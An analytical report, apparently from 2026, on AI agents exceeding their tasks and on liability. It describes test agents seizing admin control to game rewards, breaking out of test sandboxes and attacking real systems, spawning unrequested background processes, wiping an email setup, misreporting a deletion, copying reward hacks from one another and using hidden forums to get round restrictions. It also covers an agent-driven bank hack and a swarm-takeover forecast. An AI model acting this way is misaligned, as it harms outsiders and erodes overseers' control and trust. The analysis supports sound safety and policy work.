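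OpenAI, by contrast, describes its incident as misaligned behaviour caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It traces part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and software rewards the ones that succeed. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a mock social network show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of the machine, used it to change the time, and got the reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind its research model.

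Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the cases. OpenAI's instructions made clear which method was allowed, and its agents knowingly used others. Anthropic's agents were working from a false statement about their internet access. But OpenAI had operational failures too, including the alert on June 27, and a false belief can't fully explain Anthropic's cases, because Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising that its target was real.

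The AISI incident made Anthropic's first explanation harder to defend. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still targeted real people. This isn't conclusive, because AISI's evidence is mixed so far and it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had also led the agent to think the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. In others, it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly but still broke the rules.

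By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists a failure of operational security and two alignment failures as causes. The first alignment failure is motivated reasoning. Models that saw evidence that they were on the real internet may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The argument from the year 2026 looks like an example. The second is recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

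Anthropic also tested what might cause such behaviour. It trained a model on 80 exercises in which cheating was possible, then put it in simulations that drew on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to much worse behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't establish what caused any particular incident. Anthropic doubts that cheating in training was the only cause.

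The revised position is more convincing. Better containment would probably have prevented all these incidents, so there clearly was an operational failure. But the models responded differently to similar evidence. The research model in Anthropic's tests stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 did not. Three incidents aren't a controlled comparison, as Anthropic points out, but they suggest that a model's training matters as well as its containment. Whoever runs a test can improve the containment, but only the developer can retrain the model, and companies that build products on the model will inherit its behavior.

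### Overreach in everyday tasks

These agents were all trying to hack something, which few people ask of a personal assistant. The closest evidence on more ordinary work comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The team set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Four ran on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and almost complete freedom on their own cloud computers. Over two weeks, 20 researchers gave them requests and tried to make them fail.

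One researcher asked an agent to record the time in a file and then watch whether the file went out of date. The agent started two background programs that would run forever and announced that the setup was complete. The request had not called for permanent monitoring. In another case, an agent mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly so the two could compare. It cleared up the confusion by itself after about six minutes.

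A third case did more damage. A researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually suggested resetting its whole email setup, and did so after the researcher confirmed twice. This cut the agent off from its mail, and the owner had to reinstall everything by hand. The agent said the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The researcher had pushed hard for the deletion, so this was partly manipulation, but the agent itself proposed the reset, a drastic measure that its owner would never have approved.

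These mistakes can also harm outsiders. One agent published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. The harm was small, but it required no attacker or hacking skill.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures happen, not to estimate how often. Their agents also had much more freedom than most commercial ones. For example, the agents had no restrictions on their tools, whereas Muse has Sentinel to check its actions. The participants, unlike most users, were trying to cause trouble.

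The agents also did too little at least as readily as they did too much. They rarely took initiative and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. That may be changing as developers train models to persist. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the unauthorised message board.

### From tests to released products

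AISI says there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". Released products have more safeguards, which is one reason to expect less of it there. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack systems outside its task during ExploitGym. ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions could reduce this rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran preliminary experiments on transcripts with the reviewer it offers for Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer is a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in those transcripts. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its agents did.

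These results come from the companies that sell the products, and they concern hacking. A filter that looks for malicious code isn't designed to catch an agent that cancels someone's orders or publishes a list of names. Standing instructions to stay within the task may help in such cases, as may having the agent ask for approval before an action that is hard to undo. But we can't infer from OpenAI's hundredfold improvement how much these measures help with shopping or email.

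The failure rates are also poor estimates of how often a product, such as a personal agent, will exceed its task, because it works under different conditions. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12, which is nearly 2,000 times as high. Some of this difference must come from test conditions. AISI gave its agents internet access in every run, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have gained access, whether or not it did.

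The tests do show that developers can't rely on a model's safety training alone. Anthropic's models had their safety training in place during the incidents, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public, although the tested version lacked some of its usual protections. The tests also suggest that the risk is higher when an agent can't complete its task by legitimate means. OpenAI's agents went furthest out of bounds on tasks that no model had ever solved. Personal agents will regularly face tasks they can't complete, such as when a concert has sold out or a shop doesn't deliver to the user's address. In most cases they will probably just report the problem, as they should, but developers most need to check how agents behave in these situations.

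A lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that products are safe. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its tests and still took months to find the first incidents, and its initial search missed one. When a released agent harms an outsider, the deployer may have a record, but the victim usually won't and may not know an agent was involved.

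## Agents used by criminals, and harms from many agents together

Securing the dishwasher owner's agent does little against misuse or aggregate harm, because these come from agents that belong to other people. Even if her agent never obeyed a stranger and never exceeded its task, a criminal could still use his own agent to steal her records from her bank. The parts shop's website could also go down because ten thousand other well-behaved agents visited it at once.

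### What agents change for an attacker

To hack into a company, an attacker has to find its internet-facing machines, look for weak points, adapt code to exploit them, and search through whatever they obtain. Older hacking tools mostly automate single steps, but an agent can link the steps because it reads the result of each attempt and decides what to try next.

Agents make attacks cheaper. An attack is worth trying when the chance of success, multiplied by the value of the haul, exceeds the cost of the attempt. As an invented example, suppose a skilled hacker's time costs $2,000 per target, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and a success brings in $10,000. The expected return is $500, so the attack isn't worth trying. If an agent can make the attempt for $50, it is worth trying even if the agent succeeds only half as often. Small organisations that were never worth a criminal's time may therefore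 be at risk now.

Agents also let one person attack more targets. If software does a fraction *a* of the work, a person doing the rest can handle 1/(1 − *a*) times as many targets, which is five times as many at 80% and ten times at 90%. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group aimed AI agents at about 30 targets around the world, and the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations independently, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios calls it the first documented cyberattack that AI largely executed. The real gain may have been smaller than five or ten times, because the formula assumes that every operation would take a person equally long, and the steps left to people may have been the slow ones.

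### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, hackers stole customer data from South Korean financial firms. Regulators initially reported seven affected firms, but by October 14 they had counted 16, with about 100,000 personal records exposed, including names, contact details and national registration numbers (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The regulators still called these "suspected" AI-agent attacks and were checking whether one group was behind them all.

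The best evidence of AI's role comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which traced the attacks it studied to a single internet address and found a copy of ARTEX there. ARTEX is an agent for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. A Chinese security engineer had published it on GitHub earlier in the year, with a notice against using it on live systems, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). ARTEX is a harness, and the user must supply the model.

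Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that the attacker mostly used ARTEX to find vulnerabilities and compromise particular services. The attacker got into one bank through a service that brokers use to check on loan applications, and into another through a system for employees' mobile work. Coker's account of CrowdStrike's findings doesn't give the percentage of the work done by the AI. A person was clearly still involved, since someone had written a prompt in Chinese telling the model how to conduct its tests.

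It is unclear how much the attacker relied on Anthropic's Claude, which many headlines named. ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in some sessions connected it to models from two other companies, Zhipu AI and xAI. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that the published findings don't identify the model behind the remaining sessions. Training Claude to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent misuse of Claude Code when it is running another company's model.

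Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told reporters that AI agents allow "one human to target many customers in a very short period of time". Attacks on sixteen firms in roughly two weeks would fit that description, if one person did carry them all out. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, went further and said it was now possible to "use AI to hack with ease even without specialized skills". The attacker's carelessness gives his claim some support, since CrowdStrike found session histories in folders that anyone could open. In one session, the user asked for help with a résumé and gave an age, a university and a home town. But *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) notes that these details were inconsistent and unverified, so they could be a false trail.

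Agents have done much less to change the weaknesses that let attackers in. Regulators inspected 555 South Korean financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them. Common ones were missing security updates, poor authentication on outside-facing systems, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. The inspections don't establish how the attacker got into each of the 16 firms, but they suggest that many firms could have made a break-in harder with measures that long predate AI. A bank could also have run ARTEX on its own systems first. Agents give firms less time to fix these weaknesses, because an attacker who can scan hundreds of firms will find a missing update sooner.

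Agents also do not guarantee criminals a profit. CrowdStrike judged, with moderate confidence, that the attacker wanted money. But the session records that Bot Mutiny describes contain no specific plan for making any, and the attacker had to ask Claude for online groups that trade in stolen Korean data.

ARTEX's developer responded by withdrawing the public code, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Modified copies in English and Korean remain available. At the end of October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a separate group using the tool with DeepSeek and another commercial model against high-value targets.

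### Overload and errors that spread

Misuse at least has a culprit. With aggregate harm, it's possible that nobody did anything wrong.

The simplest kind of harm from many agents together is overload. If ten thousand agents each open 30 pages of the parts shop's site within ten minutes, the shop has to answer 500 requests a second. An agent that mistakes a slow page for a failed one may try again, which adds to the load that caused the delay. People also retry, but they give up sooner. This happened on a small scale at OpenAI in July, when its test agents overloaded one of the company's internal services.

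Errors can also pass from agent to agent. Suppose one agent posts the wrong part number on the repair forum, and other agents repeat it on their owners' sites. An agent that later finds the number in five places may treat the agreement as confirmation, although all five copies come from one mistake. This can happen even if no agent is careless by the standards we'd apply to a person who checked five websites.

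When agents respond to each other's actions as well as their words, errors can grow as they spread. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, give the "flash crash" of 2010 as a precedent. Automated trading programs reacted to each other's trades and contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that SIPRI says cost about $1 trillion. Most prices recovered the same day, so the lasting loss was smaller. Unlike those programs, which followed fixed rules, agents built on language models can respond differently to the same input, so their joint behaviour is harder to test in advance.

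### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Agents may also imitate bad behaviour. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack found agents that joined in partly because others were already doing it, but no one can tell from an incident like this how much of the behaviour came from imitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have mostly attracted agents that would have misbehaved anyway.

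An experiment can separate the two explanations by controlling what each agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 such experiments with six advanced models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. Each agent had to write a program and run it against a set of tests. One test contained a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating included writing a program that deliberately gave the wrong answer for that one test.

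Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

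In further experiments, Vaid changed only the cheat's label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another version, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that the record also shows them how to pass a test that no program can pass without cheating. The second effect would explain why rejecting a cheat did so little to stop later agents from cheating.

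Warnings worked better when they came early. When an honest agent warned its team in the chat about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the record already listed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

To study how cheating spreads over longer distances, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments, since nobody assigned the later cheaters to their neighbours at random. On a second problem the cheat didn't spread, and all 3,055 submissions were honest.

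The results also depended on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another team's finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the result may not hold for Claude models in general.

A study at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern among 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a way to make the automatic checker accept a false proof. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. About 24% of the agents objected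 by auditing the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheats, even though they outnumbered them.

The agents in these experiments were in closed systems and trying to pass a test, which most personal agents aren't doing. But the open internet shares many features with those systems, such as forum replies marked as solutions and code with thousands of downloads. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems created more than 3,700 identities on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki and left roughly 18,000 posts there, trading answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged the incident after it became public, and researchers have since found at least ten more sites that its agents used for unauthorised messages.

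### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook was built for agents to interact with each other. They post and comment on it while people watch. Many of them run directly on their owners' computers, with access to files and other communication tools.

Independent security reviews found that Moltbook lacked basic safeguards, according to iHLS's *The Security Risks Behind the Internet’s First Social Network for AI Agents*. Researchers could read credentials and internal messages with simple inspection techniques. They could also impersonate agents, change existing posts and create huge numbers of fake accounts.

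These ordinary flaws are more dangerous on a site whose readers may act on what they read. Someone who can edit a popular post can put hidden instructions in front of every agent that opens it, and many fake accounts can make a bad idea look widely accepted. An owner can't fix either problem by configuring her own agent carefully. iHLS describes what researchers were able to do, which isn't evidence that criminals did it.

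The missing identity checks also meant that nobody could reliably tell whether a post on Moltbook came from an agent acting alone, an agent guided by a person, or a person pretending to be an agent. Strange behaviour on the site is therefore poor evidence of how agents behave when left alone.

### Whether a swarm could take over the internet

In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control, and a persistent one would survive attempts to remove it. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and used the forecast to argue that AI companies should slow down.

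His argument, as Franzen presents it, has three premises:

1. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already formed a "fanatically devoted collective", and sometimes sacrificed their own results for the group.
2. AI capabilities are improving at an accelerating rate, so a later swarm could do the same things far more effectively.
3. Guardrails may not improve in time to stop it.

In this sentence, Amodei forecasts what a swarm could do but gives no probability that one will do it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he agreed about the need to "pace the frontier", which is agreement with the policy but not necessarily with the forecast.

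Several security experts interviewed for *The agents that could take over the internet* (Sabin, 2026) objected to the idea of such a takeover. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called taking over the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive, because it is many separate networks running different technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel thought the idea far-fetched and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between concept and reality. Sabin adds that the Hugging Face agents were running in a test with their safety filters switched off.

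Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made a more specific objection. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run because the hijacked devices do the work. A swarm also needs AI models and the computing power to run them, which Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company that sells access can notice and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, nobody can cut it off that way, but someone has to pay for the computers.

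Two other experts in the same article were closer to Amodei, though neither defended the claim about the entire internet. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought swarms could do many billions of dollars of damage today by compromising just a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti argued that thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption.

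Developers can cut off access to their models, but this control is weaker than it sounds. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker in South Korea probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, which makes it harder for a developer to know whom to cut off. A swarm of agents could also steal computing power, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack briefly did. But large models need powerful hardware, so a botnet made of home routers and cheap cameras couldn't run them.

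Dhamani's objection is strong against a literal takeover, and Amodei hasn't explained how a takeover would work. The objection is much weaker against a botnet that controls a small fraction of the internet and keeps coming back. Such a botnet might be enough to cause damage on the scale Amodei describes. The period he named starts in March 2027, so it's too early to judge his forecast by results.

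### Costs that fall on outsiders

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The standard example is a factory that saves money by polluting a river. The factory and its customers share the saving, while people downstream are left with the pollution. When the dishwasher owner's agent visits 20 shops to save her $3, she and the deployer benefit, while 19 of the shops serve pages without making a sale.

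Externalities lead companies to spend too little on prevention. Suppose a security measure would cost a bank $10 million and prevent $6 million of expected losses to the bank and $12 million to its customers. The measure is worth its cost because it prevents $18 million of losses in total, but a bank that counts only its own losses won't buy it.

Customers who leave can shift some of the cost back to the bank. Park (2026) reports in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* that demand deposits at South Korea's five largest lenders fell about 3% in 11 days after the breaches, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. The banks responded by spending more on security. But deposits move for many reasons, and a combined total can't show whether the banks with the worst security lost the most.

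An attacker who misuses an agent ought to pay for the damage but can rarely be made to. The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) reports that the culprits remain unknown in 16 of 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial companies since 2024. Several other parties could each have made the crime harder, including the banks, the model companies, the reseller and ARTEX's author. But each can blame the others, and none would receive the full benefit of its own precautions.

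When many agents cause harm together, each deployer's share of the cause is even smaller. If 20 deployers each send 5% of the traffic that brings down the parts shop, a deployer that slows its agents will reduce the load by at most 5%, and its own users will be last in the queue for pumps. A company can test its own agents, but SIPRI found no framework that requires or even enables AI companies to test how their agents behave with competitors' agents. The shop has the strongest reason to prevent the overload, but without agent identity it can't tell which deployers to call.

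## What being responsible means and how to decide who should be

When many agents bring down a small shop's website, the shop's owner, the deployers and a regulator may agree on every fact and still disagree about who was responsible, because they mean different things by the word. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four meanings taken from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Someone is causally responsible for a harm if they were one of its causes. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position, such as a lifeguard's duty to watch the pool. Liability means that someone can be punished or made to pay compensation after harm has occurred. Moral responsibility means having to answer for what happened, and it requires that the person could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result.

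The dispute over agents is mainly about preventive responsibility, a kind of role responsibility that consists of the duty to take precautions before any harm occurs. The duty to repair damage is separate, since an insurer pays for a fire it had no part in.

Suppose a fraudster hides text on the repair forum that causes the dishwasher owner's agent to send the pump to his address. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. The fraudster's text meets this definition, but so do the forum's page, the model's mistake and the owner's request for a pump, so identifying causes does little to show who should be responsible. The deployer arguably had the duty to prevent the theft, since its harness could have compared the delivery address with the owner's. The fraudster is liable, but nobody can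 find him. The owner's card company may refund her $74 and recover it from the shop, which then bears the loss even though it filled the order as placed.

Liability can also fall on whoever was closest to the accident. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber. Porter and colleagues call this the "liability sink" problem. The user of a personal agent could end up in the same position because she clicked "approve". Porter and colleagues suggest checking that any duty is clear, suited to its context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. A duty on users to inspect every page their agents read would not be achievable, and it would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

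### Control, knowledge, benefit and money

The most obvious test for who should be responsible for preventing harm is control, because it makes no sense to require people to stop something they can't. In July 2026, only OpenAI could call off the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But control can be too blunt to be useful. For example, a firm that carries an agent's traffic can cut the agent off, but it usually can't block only one action, such as a change of address, while letting another through, such as an order for a pump.

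Responsibility also depends on what a party knew or should have known. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive needn't have foreseen the specific mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. Prompt injection is a familiar attack, so a deployer can't excuse itself by saying it had never seen this particular hidden sentence. But knowledge is scattered, as it was in the pump purchase. If no party knows enough to act alone, the first duty may be to share information.

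People also argue that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay to make it safer. This seems fair, and it makes the price of an agent reflect the harm agents do. The principle is less helpful for choosing who should act, because users, deployers and shops all gain from a sale, and some of them can do nothing about hijacking.

Ability to pay has the same weakness. Meta can afford more precautions than a volunteer who maintains an open-source harness, but the volunteer may be the only person who can fix a flaw in it. A rich company could, however, fund a fix that someone else carries out.

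### The cheapest precaution

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. He reasoned that someone should take a precaution when its cost, B, is less than P × L, the probability of the loss times its size. If the precaution would make the loss less likely but not rule it out, B should be compared with the reduction in P × L.

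The rule counts losses no matter who suffers them, so it corrects for externalities. By this standard, the bank in the earlier example should buy its $10 million security measure, because the measure prevents $18 million in total losses.

Hand's rule can require several parties to guard against the same loss. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the party that could avoid the loss most cheaply, the least-cost avoider, should bear its cost. One advantage is that a court or regulator only has to pick the party best placed to find the best precaution, rather than work out the precaution itself. That party then has a financial reason to look for it.

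An invented example shows how to apply the two ideas together. Suppose agents make 1,000,000 purchases and attackers hijack 200 of them (0.02%). Each hijacking causes a loss of $150, so the total loss is $30,000. A developer can build a filter for $12,000 that prevents 60% of the total loss. A shop can install a check for $5,000 that prevents 50% of the loss on its own sales.

| Precaution | Loss prevented | Cost | Net saving |
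|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's filter | $18,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Check, if one marketplace handles every sale | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Filter and marketplace check together | $24,000 | $17,000 | $7,000 |
| Checks at 100 separate shops | $15,000 | $500,000 | −$485,000 |

In the third row, the filter is assumed to catch 60% of whatever the check misses. The filter and the marketplace's check would each pass Hand's test on its own. But once the check is in place, only $15,000 of loss remains, and the filter would cost $12,000 to prevent $9,000 of it. The marketplace is the least-cost avoider, and the developer should not pay for the filter.

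Which party is the least-cost avoider depends heavily on how many companies would have to duplicate the work. With 100 shops, the filter is clearly the better choice. It is already better with two, because two checks cost $10,000 and save only $5,000 net. Duplication can also make the filter the worse choice. If the purchases were spread over three developers' models and each developer had to build its own $12,000 filter, the filters would cost $36,000 and prevent $18,000 in losses.

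If the 100 shops refund their customers' losses, they have a reason to pay for the filter. Each would contribute $120 and avoid an average of $180 in losses. But a shop would save even more if the other 99 paid and it didn't, so the deal may fail unless someone organises it or makes contributions compulsory.

Real cases are harder to calculate. Nobody has a good estimate of how often attackers hijack purchases, and P changes when attackers adapt. A filter that stops 60% of attacks this month may stop far fewer once criminals have practised against it, or they may move to shops without one. Some losses have no obvious price, such as the exposure of 100,000 South Koreans' personal records. And the cheapest way to avoid a harm might be for the victims to stay offline, but it would be unfair to require that of people who never chose to use an agent.

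### The problem of many hands

Even with good tests, responsibility can be hard to assign when many parties contribute to one result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Blaming only individuals may punish people who could not have prevented the outcome, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, whatever each did.

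*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI law and ethics, gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's design made matters worse. Several people were responsible, but it is hard to determine how much each of them was responsible for.

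The overloaded parts shop has the same structure. Suppose the 20 deployers send equal shares of its traffic, and the site can handle 16 shares but crashes at 17. Each deployer can truthfully claim that the site would have crashed without its agents, since the other 19 were more than enough. Thompson objects that if this excuse works for one party, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible for a crash they jointly produced. The causal test that Porter and colleagues use avoids this result. Any 17 deployers are enough to crash the site, and that group would not be enough without every one of its members, so each of the 20 counts as a cause.

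Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be impossible to decide who crashed the site but easy to find out which deployers let their agents retry a slow page without limit. He admits that this approach has limits, because the harm can be much greater than the sum of the individual faults.

Thompson therefore mainly proposes that, after a failure, an organisation should appoint particular people to watch for defects in how it works and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, it will be clear whom to blame for the next failure, however many people were involved. He wants these overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but concedes that the two requirements conflict, because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. The proposal would have suited OpenAI in June, when its on-call staff traced an alert to a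 hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. It is harder to apply to the parts shop, because the 20 deployers have no common management that could appoint overseers.

### The responsibility gap

Too many people were responsible for the ferry disaster. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine learns, there can be no one responsible for what it does. If an ordinary machine works as its manual describes, its operator is responsible for what it does, and if it is faulty, the manufacturer is. This division is fair because the manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, which gives her control over it.

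A machine that changes its own rules while in use upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower, then leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and its manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias holds that people can justly be blamed only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts. He concludes that nobody is responsible for the lift's behaviour, and that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

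*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents and warns that an agent could commit a crime for which no one is responsible. It adds that even a single agent involves something like many hands, because its behaviour depends on the deployer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own output, and what tools and other agents return. The parallel with the lift is not exact, because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so an agent usually learns only through the notes it keeps. But its developer still can't predict what it will do in every situation, so Matthias's worry remains.

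*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides philosophers into fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it, and others who propose ways of closing it. One of Matthias's examples partly supports the deflationists. If a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, he writes, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. Sharing the cost this way pays for repairs but gives nobody much reason to prevent the next accident.

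A better reply is that Matthias asks for too much foresight. Thompson's standard requires foreseeing only the kind of harm. AISI's staff could hardly have predicted that an agent would invent several people to pressure a software maintainer. But they could have predicted that an agent with open internet access might act outside its test, and AISI admits it had accepted this risk.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) instead draws on work by the philosopher Sven Nyholm. It argues that an agent acts in partnership with the people who design and supervise it, so responsibility for its actions can extend to both users and developers. This is convincing when people actually supervise the agent, but much less so for a user who has been told that the agent will handle everything.

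The gap also matters less for prevention than for blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that Matthias's thesis concerns who deserves blame after a machine's mistake, and doesn't remove developers' duties. Unpredictability is a reason for them to think harder about possible harm before release. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which suggests that he doesn't see it as inevitable.

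Companies may still benefit from the gap. Porter and colleagues warn that companies can use the complexity of their systems to avoid responsibility. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how an agent's autonomy can shield its user, deployer and developer from legal claims.

### Shared responsibility

Companies that sell agents usually say that everyone is responsible for reducing the risks. The phrase "shared responsibility" comes from cloud computing, where it has a fairly precise meaning. The provider secures the cloud itself, and the customer secures whatever it puts there. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), by the analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case, reports that many early customers wrongly assumed the provider was protecting their data, and Amazon had to teach them otherwise.

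The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief borrows the phrase but divides the work less clearly. Developers can anticipate how people will deploy their models, and have continuing work to do against prompt injection. Deployers can limit and monitor what agents do, and users decide how much to trust them with. The brief defines the makers of tools and harnesses but gives them no task, and it says only that shops and other third parties may be able to detect an agent's scope of authority. The Forum sensibly says that guidance should match the layers each party directly controls, but it doesn't specify what happens when two parties control the same layer or when one fails to act.

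Critics object that an arrangement like this lets everyone wait for someone else. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the worry as responsibility becoming "so diffuse as to lose its bite". Game theorists model this situation as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one of *n* parties could prevent a harm at cost *c*, and each would lose a larger amount *b* if nobody did. Each decides without knowing what the others will do. In the equilibrium where all act with the same probability, each party is indifferent between acting and waiting, so *c* equals *b* times the probability that all the others wait. The probability that nobody acts is then (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

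If the precaution costs $5,000 and each party stands to lose $10,000 without it, two parties will both fail to act 25% of the time. With five parties, no one acts 42% of the time. As the critics fear, adding potential protectors makes it more likely that no one acts. Making clear whose job it is may help, since in the model the problem disappears once everyone knows.

The incidents of 2026 partly support the critics. In two cases, either of two parties could have done a necessary task, but neither did. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked whether their test agents could reach the internet, and the developers of the GitHub assistant treated a project owner's tag on a bug report as consent to whatever followed.

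But other parties didn't wait. Hugging Face detected the intruders and cut them off without knowing where they came from. PyPI's security system removed the harmful package, and a maintainer on GitHub refused the malicious code. They were all protecting their own services, and they limited damage that the companies running the agents had failed to prevent. So the charge is strongest for tasks at the boundary between two companies, and much weaker for tasks a company needs to do for its own sake. Overlapping defences are valuable if somebody is clearly responsible for each one.

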